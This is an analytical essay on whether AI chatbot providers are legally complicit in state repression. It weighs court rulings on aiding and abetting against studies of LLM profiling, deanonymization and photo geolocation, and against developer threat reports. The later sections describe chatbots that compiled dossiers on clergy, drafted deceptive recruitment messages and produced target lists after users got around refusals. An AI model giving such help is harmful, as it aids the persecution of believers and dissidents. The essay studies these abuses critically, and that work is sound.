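Between those two judgments, the appeals chamber of the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, for aiding rebels who committed atrocities in Sierra Leone. His support included satellite phones as well as weapons. Satellite phones have many lawful uses and work the same way for a rebel commander as for an aid worker. The chamber held that assistance should be judged by its actual effect, not its type. This approach is the most favorable to the objection. If an ordinary phone can be substantial assistance because of what commanders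 do with it, an ordinary chatbot can be too.

The appeals court in California took a similar view in 2023, when it revived the Falun Gong practitioners' suit against Cisco. Berzon wrote that liability required assistance that was knowing and had a substantial effect, and that the complaint alleged both. The court held that the technology's possible lawful uses did not make Cisco's assistance less substantial. It also gave weight to the allegation that the Chinese authorities wanted technology that was not available in China at the time. That allegation made Cisco's contribution look larger, but the same reasoning would be less helpful to plaintiffs suing over a chatbot that the police could replace with a free download.

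Judge Morgan Christen dissented from the ruling on the Alien Tort Statute because she thought an American court should not hear a suit that accused Chinese officials. She did not object to the standard for aiding and abetting and would have joined that analysis "in an appropriate case".

Cisco is an imperfect precedent for general-purpose products because the complaint alleged customized software, training and years of support. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a company that had customized nothing could be liable. The court's reasoning about effects would extend to such a company, but a later court could treat customization as essential to liability.

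### Cox v. Sony

The closest thing to a customization test in recent American law comes from a dispute over pirated music. Cox Communications provides internet service to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies had the firm MarkMonitor trace illegal copying to particular connections, and it sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years. Sony pointed out that in that period Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

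On March 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out Cox's liability in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, said that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, for instance by promoting its software as a tool for piracy, or that the service is "tailored" to infringement. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough.

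This rule is close to the strict customization test, and under both, what the supplier learns later doesn't matter. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, objected to disregarding that knowledge. She imagined a customer who tells a shop that he needs a new internet connection because a more scrupulous provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the shop can sell him one without risking liability.

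Sotomayor still agreed that Cox should win. She would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge that is definite enough. If someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, the law can treat him as having intended to help, even if he wanted nobody to be shot. But Cox knew only which connection an infringer had used, and the infringer could have been anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password.

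She relied partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Court held that social media platforms had not aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove enough content from ISIS. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the platforms gave ISIS special treatment. She also cited a 2025 ruling in favor of Smith & Wesson and other gun manufacturers. The manufacturers knew that some dealers sold guns illegally to people who supplied Mexican cartels, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers.

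A chatbot provider may know much more than Cox or the gun makers did, because it receives the officer's instructions. Once an employee has read them, Sotomayor's reason for clearing Cox mostly no longer applies, but Thomas's still would, because he requires inducement or tailoring however much the provider knows.

### Cisco v. Doe

Three months later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (June 23, 2026) on grounds that left open whether customization matters to complicity in repression. Six justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that such suits inevitably affect foreign policy and that creating rights to sue is a task for Congress. Since the Falun Gong practitioners had no right to sue over the underlying violations, they could not sue Cisco for aiding those violations. The Court left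 in place its earlier assumption that people can sue over piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct, the offenses that lawyers recognized when Congress passed the statute.

One of the practitioners had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which makes a person liable if he "subjects" someone to torture. Eight of the nine justices agreed that this word does not cover people who merely aid the torturer.

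The majority opinion doesn't discuss customization, but Sotomayor's dissent does in its account of the allegations. She called the surveillance system "bespoke" and quoted Cisco's alleged promise "to tailor the apparatus" to the Communist Party's aims, including the campaign against Falun Gong. She also noted that Cisco did not dispute that international law recognizes liability for aiding and abetting. The disagreement was over whether the victims could sue in an American court, not whether a company that did these things would be complicit.

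In a part of the dissent that no other justice joined, Sotomayor gave examples of people who subject others to torture without carrying it out. One is an informant who describes a victim's weaknesses so that the torturer can tailor the torture to them. The informant supplies ordinary information and the torturer does the tailoring, just as the officer does with his chatbot's answers.

The decision does not support the customization test. It protects companies equally from suits under the Alien Tort Statute, whether they built a tool for persecution or sold the police an ordinary subscription. Barrett added that the political branches or international bodies might provide redress. Congress could still create a right to sue or tighten export rules.

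### Two meanings of "tailored"

The two 2026 cases use the word "tailored" differently. The dissent in *Cisco* uses it in the everyday sense of adapted by a supplier for a particular buyer's purpose. In *Cox*, a service counts as tailored to infringement only if it has no other substantial or commercially significant use. The Court took this definition from its 1984 ruling on Sony's Betamax video recorder. People could use the recorder to make and sell illegal copies, but they could also use it to record a program to watch later, so selling the recorder to the public was not contributory infringement.

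Thomas also slips into the everyday meaning when he remarks that Cox "did not tailor its service to make copyright infringement easier." The two meanings already overlapped in patent law, on which the Court modeled its rule. The patent statute refers to products "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement and exempts ordinary articles of commerce with substantial lawful uses. A part that fits only one patented machine is usually both especially made for infringement and without substantial lawful uses, but an instrument of repression can be one without the other.

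| Product | Adapted for the buyer's purpose? | No substantial lawful use? |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified chatbot | No | No |
| Residents' database with a religion field added for the police | Yes | No, although the field alone might have none |
| Thumbscrews that a manufacturer sells from a catalog | No | Yes |
| Program built for a ministry that can only detect members of a banned religion | Yes | Yes |

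An unmodified model is not tailored in either sense. The supplier changed nothing for the officer, and students and accountants use the same model lawfully every day. But a court applying the second sense would also excuse the database company, at least if it looked at the whole product. Police can use a database of residents to find missing people, and adding a religion field does not remove that use. A lawful-use test is therefore more lenient than the customization test in the case that the customization test handles best. It is stricter only about standard goods with no decent purpose, such as the thumbscrews.

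A supplier can also take advantage of the lawful-use test by adding functions. A company that sells a program that only detects believers is liable, but if it bundles the program with a word processor and a translation tool, it can claim that the package has substantial lawful uses. A court could prevent this by examining each function separately, but that would not help with a language model, which has no separate component for identifying believers. The supplier is protected because the general ability that police use to identify believers, reading a message and judging what its writer believes, is also useful to a historian or a marketing department.

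Under either meaning, a supplier of an unmodified model can still be liable if it encourages the wrongful use. For example, a company that ran a police workshop on monitoring believers with its chatbot would have induced that use, in the terms of *Cox*, even though the chatbot would still have lawful uses.

### Why a copyright rule does not settle the matter

In *Cox*, the Court interpreted a copyright statute that does not explicitly address liability for other people's infringement. The Court had recognized some such liability in earlier cases but was "loath to expand" it without instructions from Congress. That is a reason for judicial restraint in copyright law, but it does not show that a company shares no responsibility for a wrong it knowingly contributes to, and the Court did not claim that it does.

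International criminal tribunals, by contrast, have generally asked whether the helper knew that his actions would assist the crime, and Tesch was convicted on that basis. Under *Cox*, the same knowledge is not enough. The two rules cannot both apply to complicity in general, and it would be odd to choose the one from a case about music downloads for cases of persecution.

The suppliers won in both *Taamneh*, which concerned a terrorist attack, and the Smith & Wesson case, which concerned cartel violence. A defender of the customization test could fairly cite these rulings to show that the Court's caution extends well beyond copyright. But the rulings depended on what the plaintiffs had alleged about intent, knowledge and participation, not on whether the defendants had customized their products. Sotomayor's gun example shows how the same principles could apply to someone who hands over an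 ordinary product.

The consequences of refusing service also differ. When Cox disconnects a household because one person downloaded songs, everyone else who lives there loses the internet, including people who may have done nothing wrong. The music companies wanted Cox to do this based on automated notices about unidentified users. Closing one officer's chatbot account would not cut off other people's service.

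## Experiments on what unmodified models can do in surveillance analysis

Premise 2 is that some unmodified models help repressive users more than purpose-built tools do. No published study seems to measure this directly. In a direct test, one group of security analysts would use a chatbot, a second would use purpose-built software and a third would use neither, and researchers would then count how many believers each group found. Few researchers would want to run such a test, and ethics boards should not approve it.

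Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, knew of no benchmark for harmful AI behavior that treated surveillance as a separate area and was based on how agencies actually work. Hussain's case study assessed whether ChatGPT gave substantive answers to requests for help with surveillance. It did not measure how much those answers would improve a police force's performance.

Other researchers have measured how accurately models do particular parts of an analyst's job, sometimes comparing them with people or specialized systems on the same material. This is only indirect evidence for premise 2, because accuracy on a benchmark gives a force uplift only if the force has material to analyze and people to act on the results.

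### Inferring personal facts from ordinary posts

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gathered 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and worked out what they could about each person's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then tested whether nine language models could infer the same facts from the comments. GPT-4, the most accurate, got 85.5% of the facts right on its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). Sometimes it needed only one phrase. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

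The researchers did not know the true answers, so they made the answer key by reading the comments themselves, with the help of search engines and the names of the forums, which the models did not see. GPT-4's score therefore measures how well it reproduced the judgment of careful readers. Its advantage over them was speed and cost. The labeling took people about 112 hours, and the researchers estimated that the model was 240 times as fast at a hundredth of the cost, so it would need roughly half an hour. An officer who reads posts by hand would gain a lot from this, but a force that already owned good profiling software would gain less.

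More recent scores are similar, though on different data. *GraphProfiler* (2026) reports 86.7% accuracy on SynthPAI, a benchmark of synthetic comments that also covers eight attributes, and 84.6% on a second benchmark, PANDORA. GraphProfiler is itself a purpose-built tool that puts a language model inside a system for recording which post supports which conclusion. It cites evidence for over 98% of its predictions, but its accuracy on SynthPAI is within two points of simpler methods that also work from the text. The purpose-built part therefore adds documentation but little or no accuracy. An officer could identify believers without the documentation, though he might want it if he has to persuade a superior.

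The choice of model also matters. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tested four general models against older methods, including trained classifiers, on guessing Twitter users' occupations and interests from 50 tweets per user. Google's Gemini had the best results on both. GPT-4o and DeepSeek were competitive on broad occupational categories but did worse on finer ones, and Llama consistently lagged.

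None of these tests covered religion. The closest is *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), in which two models reliably identified people's political alignment even from conversations that were not openly political. Avoiding a sensitive subject may therefore not keep people safe. However, most people who chat on public forums have little reason to disguise themselves. These experiments did not test people who were trying to escape notice, as members of a banned religion have every reason to do.

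### Naming the person behind an account

A profile is of limited use to the police until they know whose it is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the names and links and asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours.

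These were easy cases, as the researchers acknowledge, because someone who advertises a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide. When they gave the agent 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists, it named nine correctly, as far as they could verify. They also split the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users in two and tried to match the halves, using only what each revealed about the user's taste. At 99% precision, meaning that 99% of the matches offered are right, their system matched only 2.8% of the users. People who had written more were much easier to match. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of the users whose halves had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

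*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 combinations of models and settings on 822 fictional interviews, which a model had written around public facts about real people so that the subject of each interview was known. The five best combinations identified 47% to 48% of the subjects using web search, and two of those five used open-weight models. Three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% without searching. When the six strongest combinations with web search marked an answer as confident, they were correct 89% to 97% of the time, so a user could discard the doubtful answers and act on the rest. However, the subjects had all introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so they were not hiding.

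The most recent experiment removed web access. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers had written anonymously for a machine learning conference in 2020. The organizers never published the reviews or the reviewers' identities, so the model cannot simply have memorized the answers. It named the right account 31% of the time on recent Reddit comments, and 69% of the time for people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

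Success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, could not name the author of any of 91 stories by writers it rated as unknown to it. This ability is therefore a serious threat to a dissident journalist with years of published columns, but little threat to a villager who belongs to the banned religion and has never posted anything, though an informer could still report him.

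### Locating photographs

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photos in California that resembled what people post online, including selfies and pictures of private homes. They asked 13 models and 268 people without special training where each photo was taken. Their strictest measure was whether a guess fell within 564 meters of the true location, the radius California law uses to define a precise location. The reasoning models that usually answered were about twice as accurate as the people. But the highest precise-location score the researchers highlight, GPT-5's, was 22% with three guesses per photo.

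Street scenes seem to be easier to locate. In *GeoAgent* (2026), which tested models on street-level imagery, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 kilometers and named the right city half the time. The human baseline was a median error of 996 kilometers and the right city 7% of the time. An error of 5 kilometers is too large for police to find a specific address in a large city, but it could be small enough to identify the town where a banned prayer meeting took place.

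### Sorting political text

General models face the toughest competition in sorting text, because a ministry with labeled examples can fine-tune a small model by training it further on them. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested both kinds of model on classifying 2,000 events of political violence from the Global Terrorism Database, and every fine-tuned model beat every general one. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same for Reddit replies to misinformation. The general models were worst at spotting replies that expressed belief in the false claim, presumably the ones a censor would most want to find.

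*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that most general models matched or beat a model fine-tuned on a large hand-labeled collection when classifying sentiment. On topic and genre, fine-tuned models beat most of the general ones. This may be because topic and genre labels follow written guidelines, which fine-tuned models have learned to apply from thousands of human-labeled examples. Sentiment may depend less on such training because anyone who reads the language has a fair idea of whether a post is angry.

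If the officer wants to know who sounds sympathetic to a strike, he can ask a chatbot today. But if his ministry uses 40 official categories of disloyalty and wants every station to apply them the same way, fine-tuning is probably worth the effort. He could also put examples into his instructions. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* predicts that this would help the general models, but notes that weeks of refining instructions can take as much effort as fine-tuning.

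### General models against systems built for the task

In 2023 researchers were still debating whether a general model could compete with a system trained for a single job. There was little evidence on tasks that resemble surveillance, but Staab and colleagues included two comparisons in their appendices.

In one experiment, GPT-4 guessed the sex of 1,900 Twitter users from their posts and was right 90.2% of the time. The best comparable entry in a 2018 contest, a model trained on 3,000 labeled users, had scored 82.2%. The researchers could not get the contest's test set and used a sample of the same size from its training data, so the two scores come from different users. In another experiment, GPT-4 predicted facts about New Yorkers from census records. For income, sex and place of birth, it nearly matched classifiers that the researchers had trained on about 100,000 records. GPT-4 needed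 no labeled examples in either experiment, so an agency without any could have used it immediately.

Later comparisons have had mixed results. Lermen and colleagues compared their system with an older matching algorithm. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) did the same using film ratings that Netflix had released without names. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the country where a street photo was taken. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested whether they could tell if two photos showed the same person.

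| Study | Task | Best result with general models | System built or trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Matching LinkedIn pages to 89,000 Hacker News accounts, at 99% precision | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Ko and colleagues | Re-identifying Netflix users from very sparse data | 79.2% | 56.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Naming the country of a street photo, standard test | 66.4% | 73.6% |
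| Jiang and colleagues | The same, with no photographer in both training and test data | 66.4% | 46.9% |
| *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* | Classifying events of political violence | 65.9% | 72.9% for the weakest fine-tuned model |
| Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel | Deciding whether two photos show the same face | 81.1% | 97.3% |

The 0.1% in the first row makes the general models look better than they should. Lermen and colleagues adapted the older algorithm from one designed for film ratings, and it had to work from a fixed list of cities, employers and programming languages. Nobody would expect a security service to rely on it. Ko and colleagues' comparison is fairer because such algorithms work best on film ratings, and the agents still scored 23 points higher.

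Lermen and colleagues got the 45.1% by combining several ordinary models into a system of their own. The companies that made the models adapted nothing for them, so the users did all the tailoring, as the objection describes. An officer with one chatbot subscription would therefore not automatically get the same result, although the simpler agent that identified 67% of the Hacker News users was much closer to what he could buy.

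The street-photo results reversed because of a flaw in the standard test. About 98% of its test photos came from photographers whose other photos were in the training data, and the specialized systems had partly learned to recognize the photographer's camera and habits instead of the place. When Jiang and colleagues ensured that no photographer had photos in both the training and test data, PLONK, the best specialized system on the standard test, lost 27 points. Gemini-3.8-Flash had never used that training data, so its score did not change. Removing the same number of photos at random made almost no difference.

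Jiang and colleagues conclude that the standard rankings understate the threat from general models. That seems right for people whose photos a security service has not already collected. But the service may hold dozens of photos that a suspect took at known locations, which gives an advantage to a system that can recognize the photographer. On a second benchmark, a specialized system called GeoRanker beat Gemini by 6 points when GeoRanker's database included other photos by the same photographer, and trailed Gemini by 9 points when it did not.

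General models have also improved quickly, so older comparisons may be poor guides to current ones. Detecting AI-written text resembles some surveillance tasks in that it involves reading a passage and judging who produced it. Earlier studies had found that trained detectors did this better than general models, but Desai and colleagues found that the best general models had caught up by late 2026. On one sample of documents, they measured how often models correctly identified both who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. The rate was 27% for GPT-4o, from 2024, 59% for GPT-5.2, from 2025, and 91% for Claude Fable 5.2.

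These results make premise 2 plausible for linking accounts to people and for working out where strangers' photos were taken. They don't prove it, because the specialized systems in these studies came from universities and research labs, and nobody has published a comparison with the products police forces buy.

### Faces, calls and records

Face matching is the clearest case in which a dedicated system is still better. Random guessing would score 50% on Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's test, so a score of 81.1% is much less impressive than it sounds. Further training did not close the gap, since FaceLLM, a general model fine-tuned on faces, averaged 74.0%, only two points above the model it came from. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) repeated the comparison with infrared and thermal images, which cameras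 can capture in the dark. A system trained for that purpose beat every general model. Both studies used only open models, the first because the licenses on the photos ruled out commercial ones, so the strongest commercial models of late 2026 might do better.

Searching a national database is much harder than comparing two photos. If a system wrongly matches one in a hundred pairs of strangers, a single search against 10 million faces returns about 100,000 wrong people. The general models in these tests would also be slow, because they had to examine photos two at a time and would need 10 million queries for one search. A dedicated system can turn each face into a list of numbers once and then compare the lists.

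Interception also requires dedicated equipment. A chatbot can summarize a phone call once somebody has recorded and transcribed it, but it cannot tap the line. Tapping requires access to the telephone company's network or to the phone itself, which police can get only through specialized products or a cooperative operator.

General-purpose models also need records to analyze. Hussain describes SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program that analyzed metadata about the communications of 55 million people to estimate who had links to terrorism. Hussain also describes China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which reportedly links identity cards to physical characteristics and continuously checks for behavior that the authorities regard as a sign of instability. A general model might be able to make some of the same judgments, but only if it had the metadata and identity records. General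 models and interception systems can therefore make each other more useful, because the model can read what the interception system collects.

### Errors across a whole population

Suppose a government wants to find 1,000 organizers of the banned religion among 10 million people. Its classifier flags 95% of the organizers (its sensitivity) and 5% of everyone else (its false positive rate). It flags 950 organizers and 499,950 other people, so only about one in 527 of the people flagged is an organizer.

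A police force that obeys the law can do very little with this list. At one hour per person, checking it would occupy about 250 officers for a year. A judge would not approve a search on a one-in-527 chance, and people the police wrongly accused could complain, sue or tell a newspaper. Such a force would probably prefer a short, reliable list, even if it missed most of its targets.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that language models can produce lists like that. They calculate that if only one account in 10,000 has a match, which is how rare the organizers are, their approach would still find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. By analogy, the police would find 90 organizers and wrongly name ten other people. But this estimate needs more evidence than the researchers had. To be that precise, a system could wrongly name only about one in a million of the people who have no match,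 and they tested 5,000 such people. Even if the system had wrongly named none of them, its true error rate could still be about one in 1,700, which would mean some 6,000 wrongly named people in a country of 10 million.

A repressive government may prefer the long list because it worries more about missing an organizer than about questioning a shopkeeper who doesn't practice the religion and has no court to complain to. It also does not need to arrest everyone on the list, since it can easily refuse passports, call people in for a talk, or post an officer outside a building. According to Hussain, the Chinese platform has sometimes led to interventions based on uncertain probabilities. False accusations can even help the government. If people know that the police might summon them because of who their friends are, many will drop those friends, and the religion will have trouble recruiting.

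A chatbot also makes it easier to shorten the list by checking it a second time. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 900 organizers and 25,000 others would remain. Using the same model for both checks would work less well because it would tend to repeat its mistakes, but the officer would lose almost nothing by trying.

Benchmarks that count every error equally can understate how useful a tool is to someone who suffers no consequences from its false alarms. The general models' seven-point deficit in classifying political violence would matter a good deal to a court, but much less to an officer who can use them immediately and has no labeled examples to train a better model.

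## Security agencies that used chatbots as analysts

The best evidence of how police forces use chatbots comes from AI developers, because the provider of a hosted chatbot can read what its users type. Benchmarks only measure what models can do with test material. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which describes the operation against Uyghurs in Syria, has a chapter on surveillance operations that the company found and stopped between January and July 2026.

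Four of its cases involve the ordinary work of an intelligence analyst, who reads material, judges it and writes it up for superiors. Anthropic links all four to the Chinese state. (Other cases, from Mali, Iran and the commercial vendor S2T, mainly concern people who used Claude to build surveillance systems.) The users worked with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not with the company's most capable ones, Fable and Mythos.

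### Dossiers and daily briefings

The closest real case to the officer with a chatbot subscription is a unit that gathered intelligence on religious groups. Its targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organizations and Falun Gong. The users appeared to be in China, and one said they were a state information security officer.

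A single operator ran four streams of work at once. The operator gave Claude material in several languages, from Chinese platforms such as WeChat and foreign ones such as Facebook, and Claude translated it, summarized it and drafted files in Chinese. The file templates had fields for each target's scandals and for "grab handles", a term the Communist Party's United Front Work Department uses for leverage over a person. The operator also collected birth dates and immigration dates and mapped religious buildings, including their floor plans. The targets included senior clergy and private citizens, and one taught at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

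According to Anthropic, Claude took the place of a team of analysts. The company's summary of trends describes a unit that had shrunk from many teams to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. But the case study gives neither a monthly total nor an earlier headcount, so it is hard to check how much labor Claude saved.

If the office produces 3,000 investigations in a month of 22 working days, that is about 136 a day, and one person working eight hours would have three and a half minutes for each, barely enough to read it. So either the office has more staff than the one operator, or many of the investigations are very short, or nobody checks most of them. Each of these is compatible with a large saving in labor, but if nobody checks the files, some of the scandals in them may be false.

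Another operation produced briefings for officials on foreign news and dissidents. Anthropic believes, with medium confidence, that a contractor ran it for government clients. Claude scored each item by political sensitivity and replaced unwelcome terms with official ones, so that "Taiwan government" became "Taiwan authorities". The briefings treated dissidents, ethnic minorities, religious organizations, and labor and student activists as threats to stability, and some recommended enforcement measures that only a state could carry out.

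The system handled from 15 to somewhat more than 30 articles a day. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to read, score and summarize an article, 30 articles take seven and a half hours, so Claude saved the contractor roughly one analyst's salary. Anthropic was struck by how routine the work had become, with a fixed schedule, standard formats and an operating manual that the user kept under version control. The company saw no novel capabilities in this case.

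### From reports to named people

Three linked users in China's local security services carried out "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One was a municipal cyber police unit, which used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to extract material from web pages, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. The unit also tracked an overseas dissident's account.

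Another user, a police academy student, asked Claude for a weekly stability maintenance report. Claude refused, but the student later obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The guidance sorted them into categories such as people to stop from petitioning the authorities, people to summon for coercive questioning, and people whose movements and communications the police should watch closely.

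The third user was a local state security bureau that had Claude write daily briefings on overseas dissidents and civil society groups. The bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers these requests the most serious of the three users' activities because they resemble scouting before an operation. The bureau also had Claude help turn its method into an internal manual, which included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The bureau evidently wanted colleagues to copy the method, but it is unclear how many did.

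In the Syrian operation, the user profiled people and then approached them. Claude used chat messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels to profile people who might be easier to recruit because of money troubles, separation from their families or disillusionment. The user singled out those with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Anthropic points out that the user could exploit those relatives only with help from security forces inside China.

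The user hoped to pay these people for reports on Uyghur units that had recently joined the new Syrian army and that China considers terrorist. That part of the operation was espionage against armed groups, not persecution of believers. But the user also located Uyghur businesses in Syria and planned a campaign of mass complaints and automated posts against Uyghur journalists abroad.

The user knew no Arabic. Over several days, Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies, and played an Arabic-speaking expert to check the drafts. Without Claude, the user would have had to find an Arabic speaker willing to deceive people, so this help differed in kind from faster summaries. However, a model that checks its own dialect may miss its own mistakes. Anthropic reports attempts at recruitment but no successful one. It concluded, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor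 for Chinese state security.

Anthropic banned the accounts in all four operations.

### Public information and edited reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes cases in which its chatbot, ChatGPT, did much less for several users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One asked who funded an X account that criticized the government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organizers. A third user asked for summaries of the day's news on subjects such as the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, which someone might previously have looked up with a search engine.

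Two more users asked for help planning surveillance systems. One wanted promotional material and project plans for a "probe" that would scan social media for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The other wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were traveling. Neither user built or ran these systems with ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not confirm that any agency ever used either of them.

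OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", a program to silence critics in China and abroad. Of the cases in this section, this one has the largest gap between what the chat log describes and what the chatbot contributed. The reports described fake accounts, forged documents, a false death notice for the dissident Jie Lijian, and operators who posed as American immigration officials to threaten a dissident. The user also described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet.

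ChatGPT mostly improved the prose. By the user's account, 300 operators worked on the program in one province alone, and the teams monitored and profiled people with AI models they ran themselves, especially Chinese open-weight ones. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, the wrong was grave but ChatGPT's contribution to it was small. A provider that judged its contribution by how shocking the conversations were would greatly overestimate it.

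OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a later, similarly modest case. Users whose vocabulary suggested ties to China's public security system asked ChatGPT to assess the risks that protests and petitions posed to public opinion. They also asked for a concept for a system that would collect posts by "key persons" and send alerts about them. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting it.

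It is unclear why Claude appears to have helped so much more. Most of the OpenAI cases date from 2025, when models were worse at long tasks, but OpenAI's last report appeared only three months before Anthropic's. The companies may also publish different kinds of cases, or their users may have wanted different things.

### What the models refused

Claude declined several requests in the Syrian operation, including some for help with covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale. ChatGPT refused to help the law enforcement user plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, after she criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. In the 2026 cases it also refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li.

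These refusals did not always protect the targets. The police academy student got the list of ten people after being refused. About two weeks after ChatGPT declined to plan the campaign against Takaichi, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards worked unevenly against the stability maintenance users. In one case, Claude complied over many sessions without intervention.

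Most of the refused requests were openly aggressive, but much of an analyst's work is clerical, such as translating a sermon, summarizing 20 posts or putting a biography into a standard format. A historian of religion might ask for the same things, so a model given only one such request has little reason to refuse it. This limits how far safeguards can reduce uplift, because chatbots save analysts the most labor on clerical work.

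But some of the work that Claude accepted did not look innocent. The religious affairs desk told it to adopt "China's standpoint" and to label Falun Gong an "evil cult", and Anthropic mentions no refusal in that case.

### Who did the tailoring

The developers' reports are good evidence that security services can use general-purpose models for repressive work without customization by the supplier. Anthropic's usage policy forbids surveillance and profiling of people without their consent. OpenAI does not allow access from China, and the users it caught in 2026 connected through VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. Neither company could plausibly have adapted its product for customers who were hiding from it.

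The users themselves turned a general chatbot into a security analyst by writing the templates, choosing the official vocabulary and naming the targets. The cyber police unit also gave Claude Code custom "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions for particular tasks. The officer in the illustration tailors his chatbot in much the same way.

Both companies would pass the customization test in every one of these cases. They did train their models to refuse harmful requests, but they did so for all customers, and the training made the models less useful to the police, so the models still count as unmodified for the purposes of the test. Passing may be the right result for a company that a user has deceived, but a company that knew everything about the use would also pass.

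### Cheaper work on familiar targets

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI concluded that the people it banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing methods, not designing new ones around it. It based this conclusion on more than 40 networks it had disrupted since February 2024, including scammers and hackers, so the finding isn't specific to surveillance. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly found that AI had made hackers more productive at tasks such as reconnaissance.

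Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. He said governments are "automating parts of the job". In nearly every case in the surveillance chapter of the September 2026 report, state-aligned organizations targeted diaspora and dissident communities that their governments had targeted before.

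Chatbots can contribute a lot to repression without changing an agency's methods, although a defender of the customization test might think otherwise. Suppose a bureau has five analysts and each needs a full eight-hour day to write a dossier. They write 100 in a month of 20 working days. If a chatbot cuts the time to ten minutes, they can write 4,800. The bureau would then have files on 4,700 more people, using the same methods and the same list of banned groups.

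An agency could also change which members of a group it profiles. A bureau that can write only 100 dossiers will probably begin with bishops and organizers, while one that can write 4,800 can also include a college teacher. The religious affairs desk did profile private citizens, but nobody has published a list of the people it watched before it had Claude, so the case doesn't show that the labor analysis required used to protect private citizens.

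A government can also use AI's productivity gains to cut staff. If the religious affairs unit did shrink from many teams to one office, some of the gains may have reduced its payroll without harming any more believers. The ability to write 4,800 dossiers is a reason to worry about a bureau's future actions, but it doesn't measure what the bureau has already done.

### The limits of the supplier's view

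Anthropic chose its cases as the "most notable and novel" it had found and warns that they are not typical. They are therefore unsuitable for estimating how much an average police user gains from a chatbot. This matters less for premise 2, which a few unusual cases would be enough to establish.

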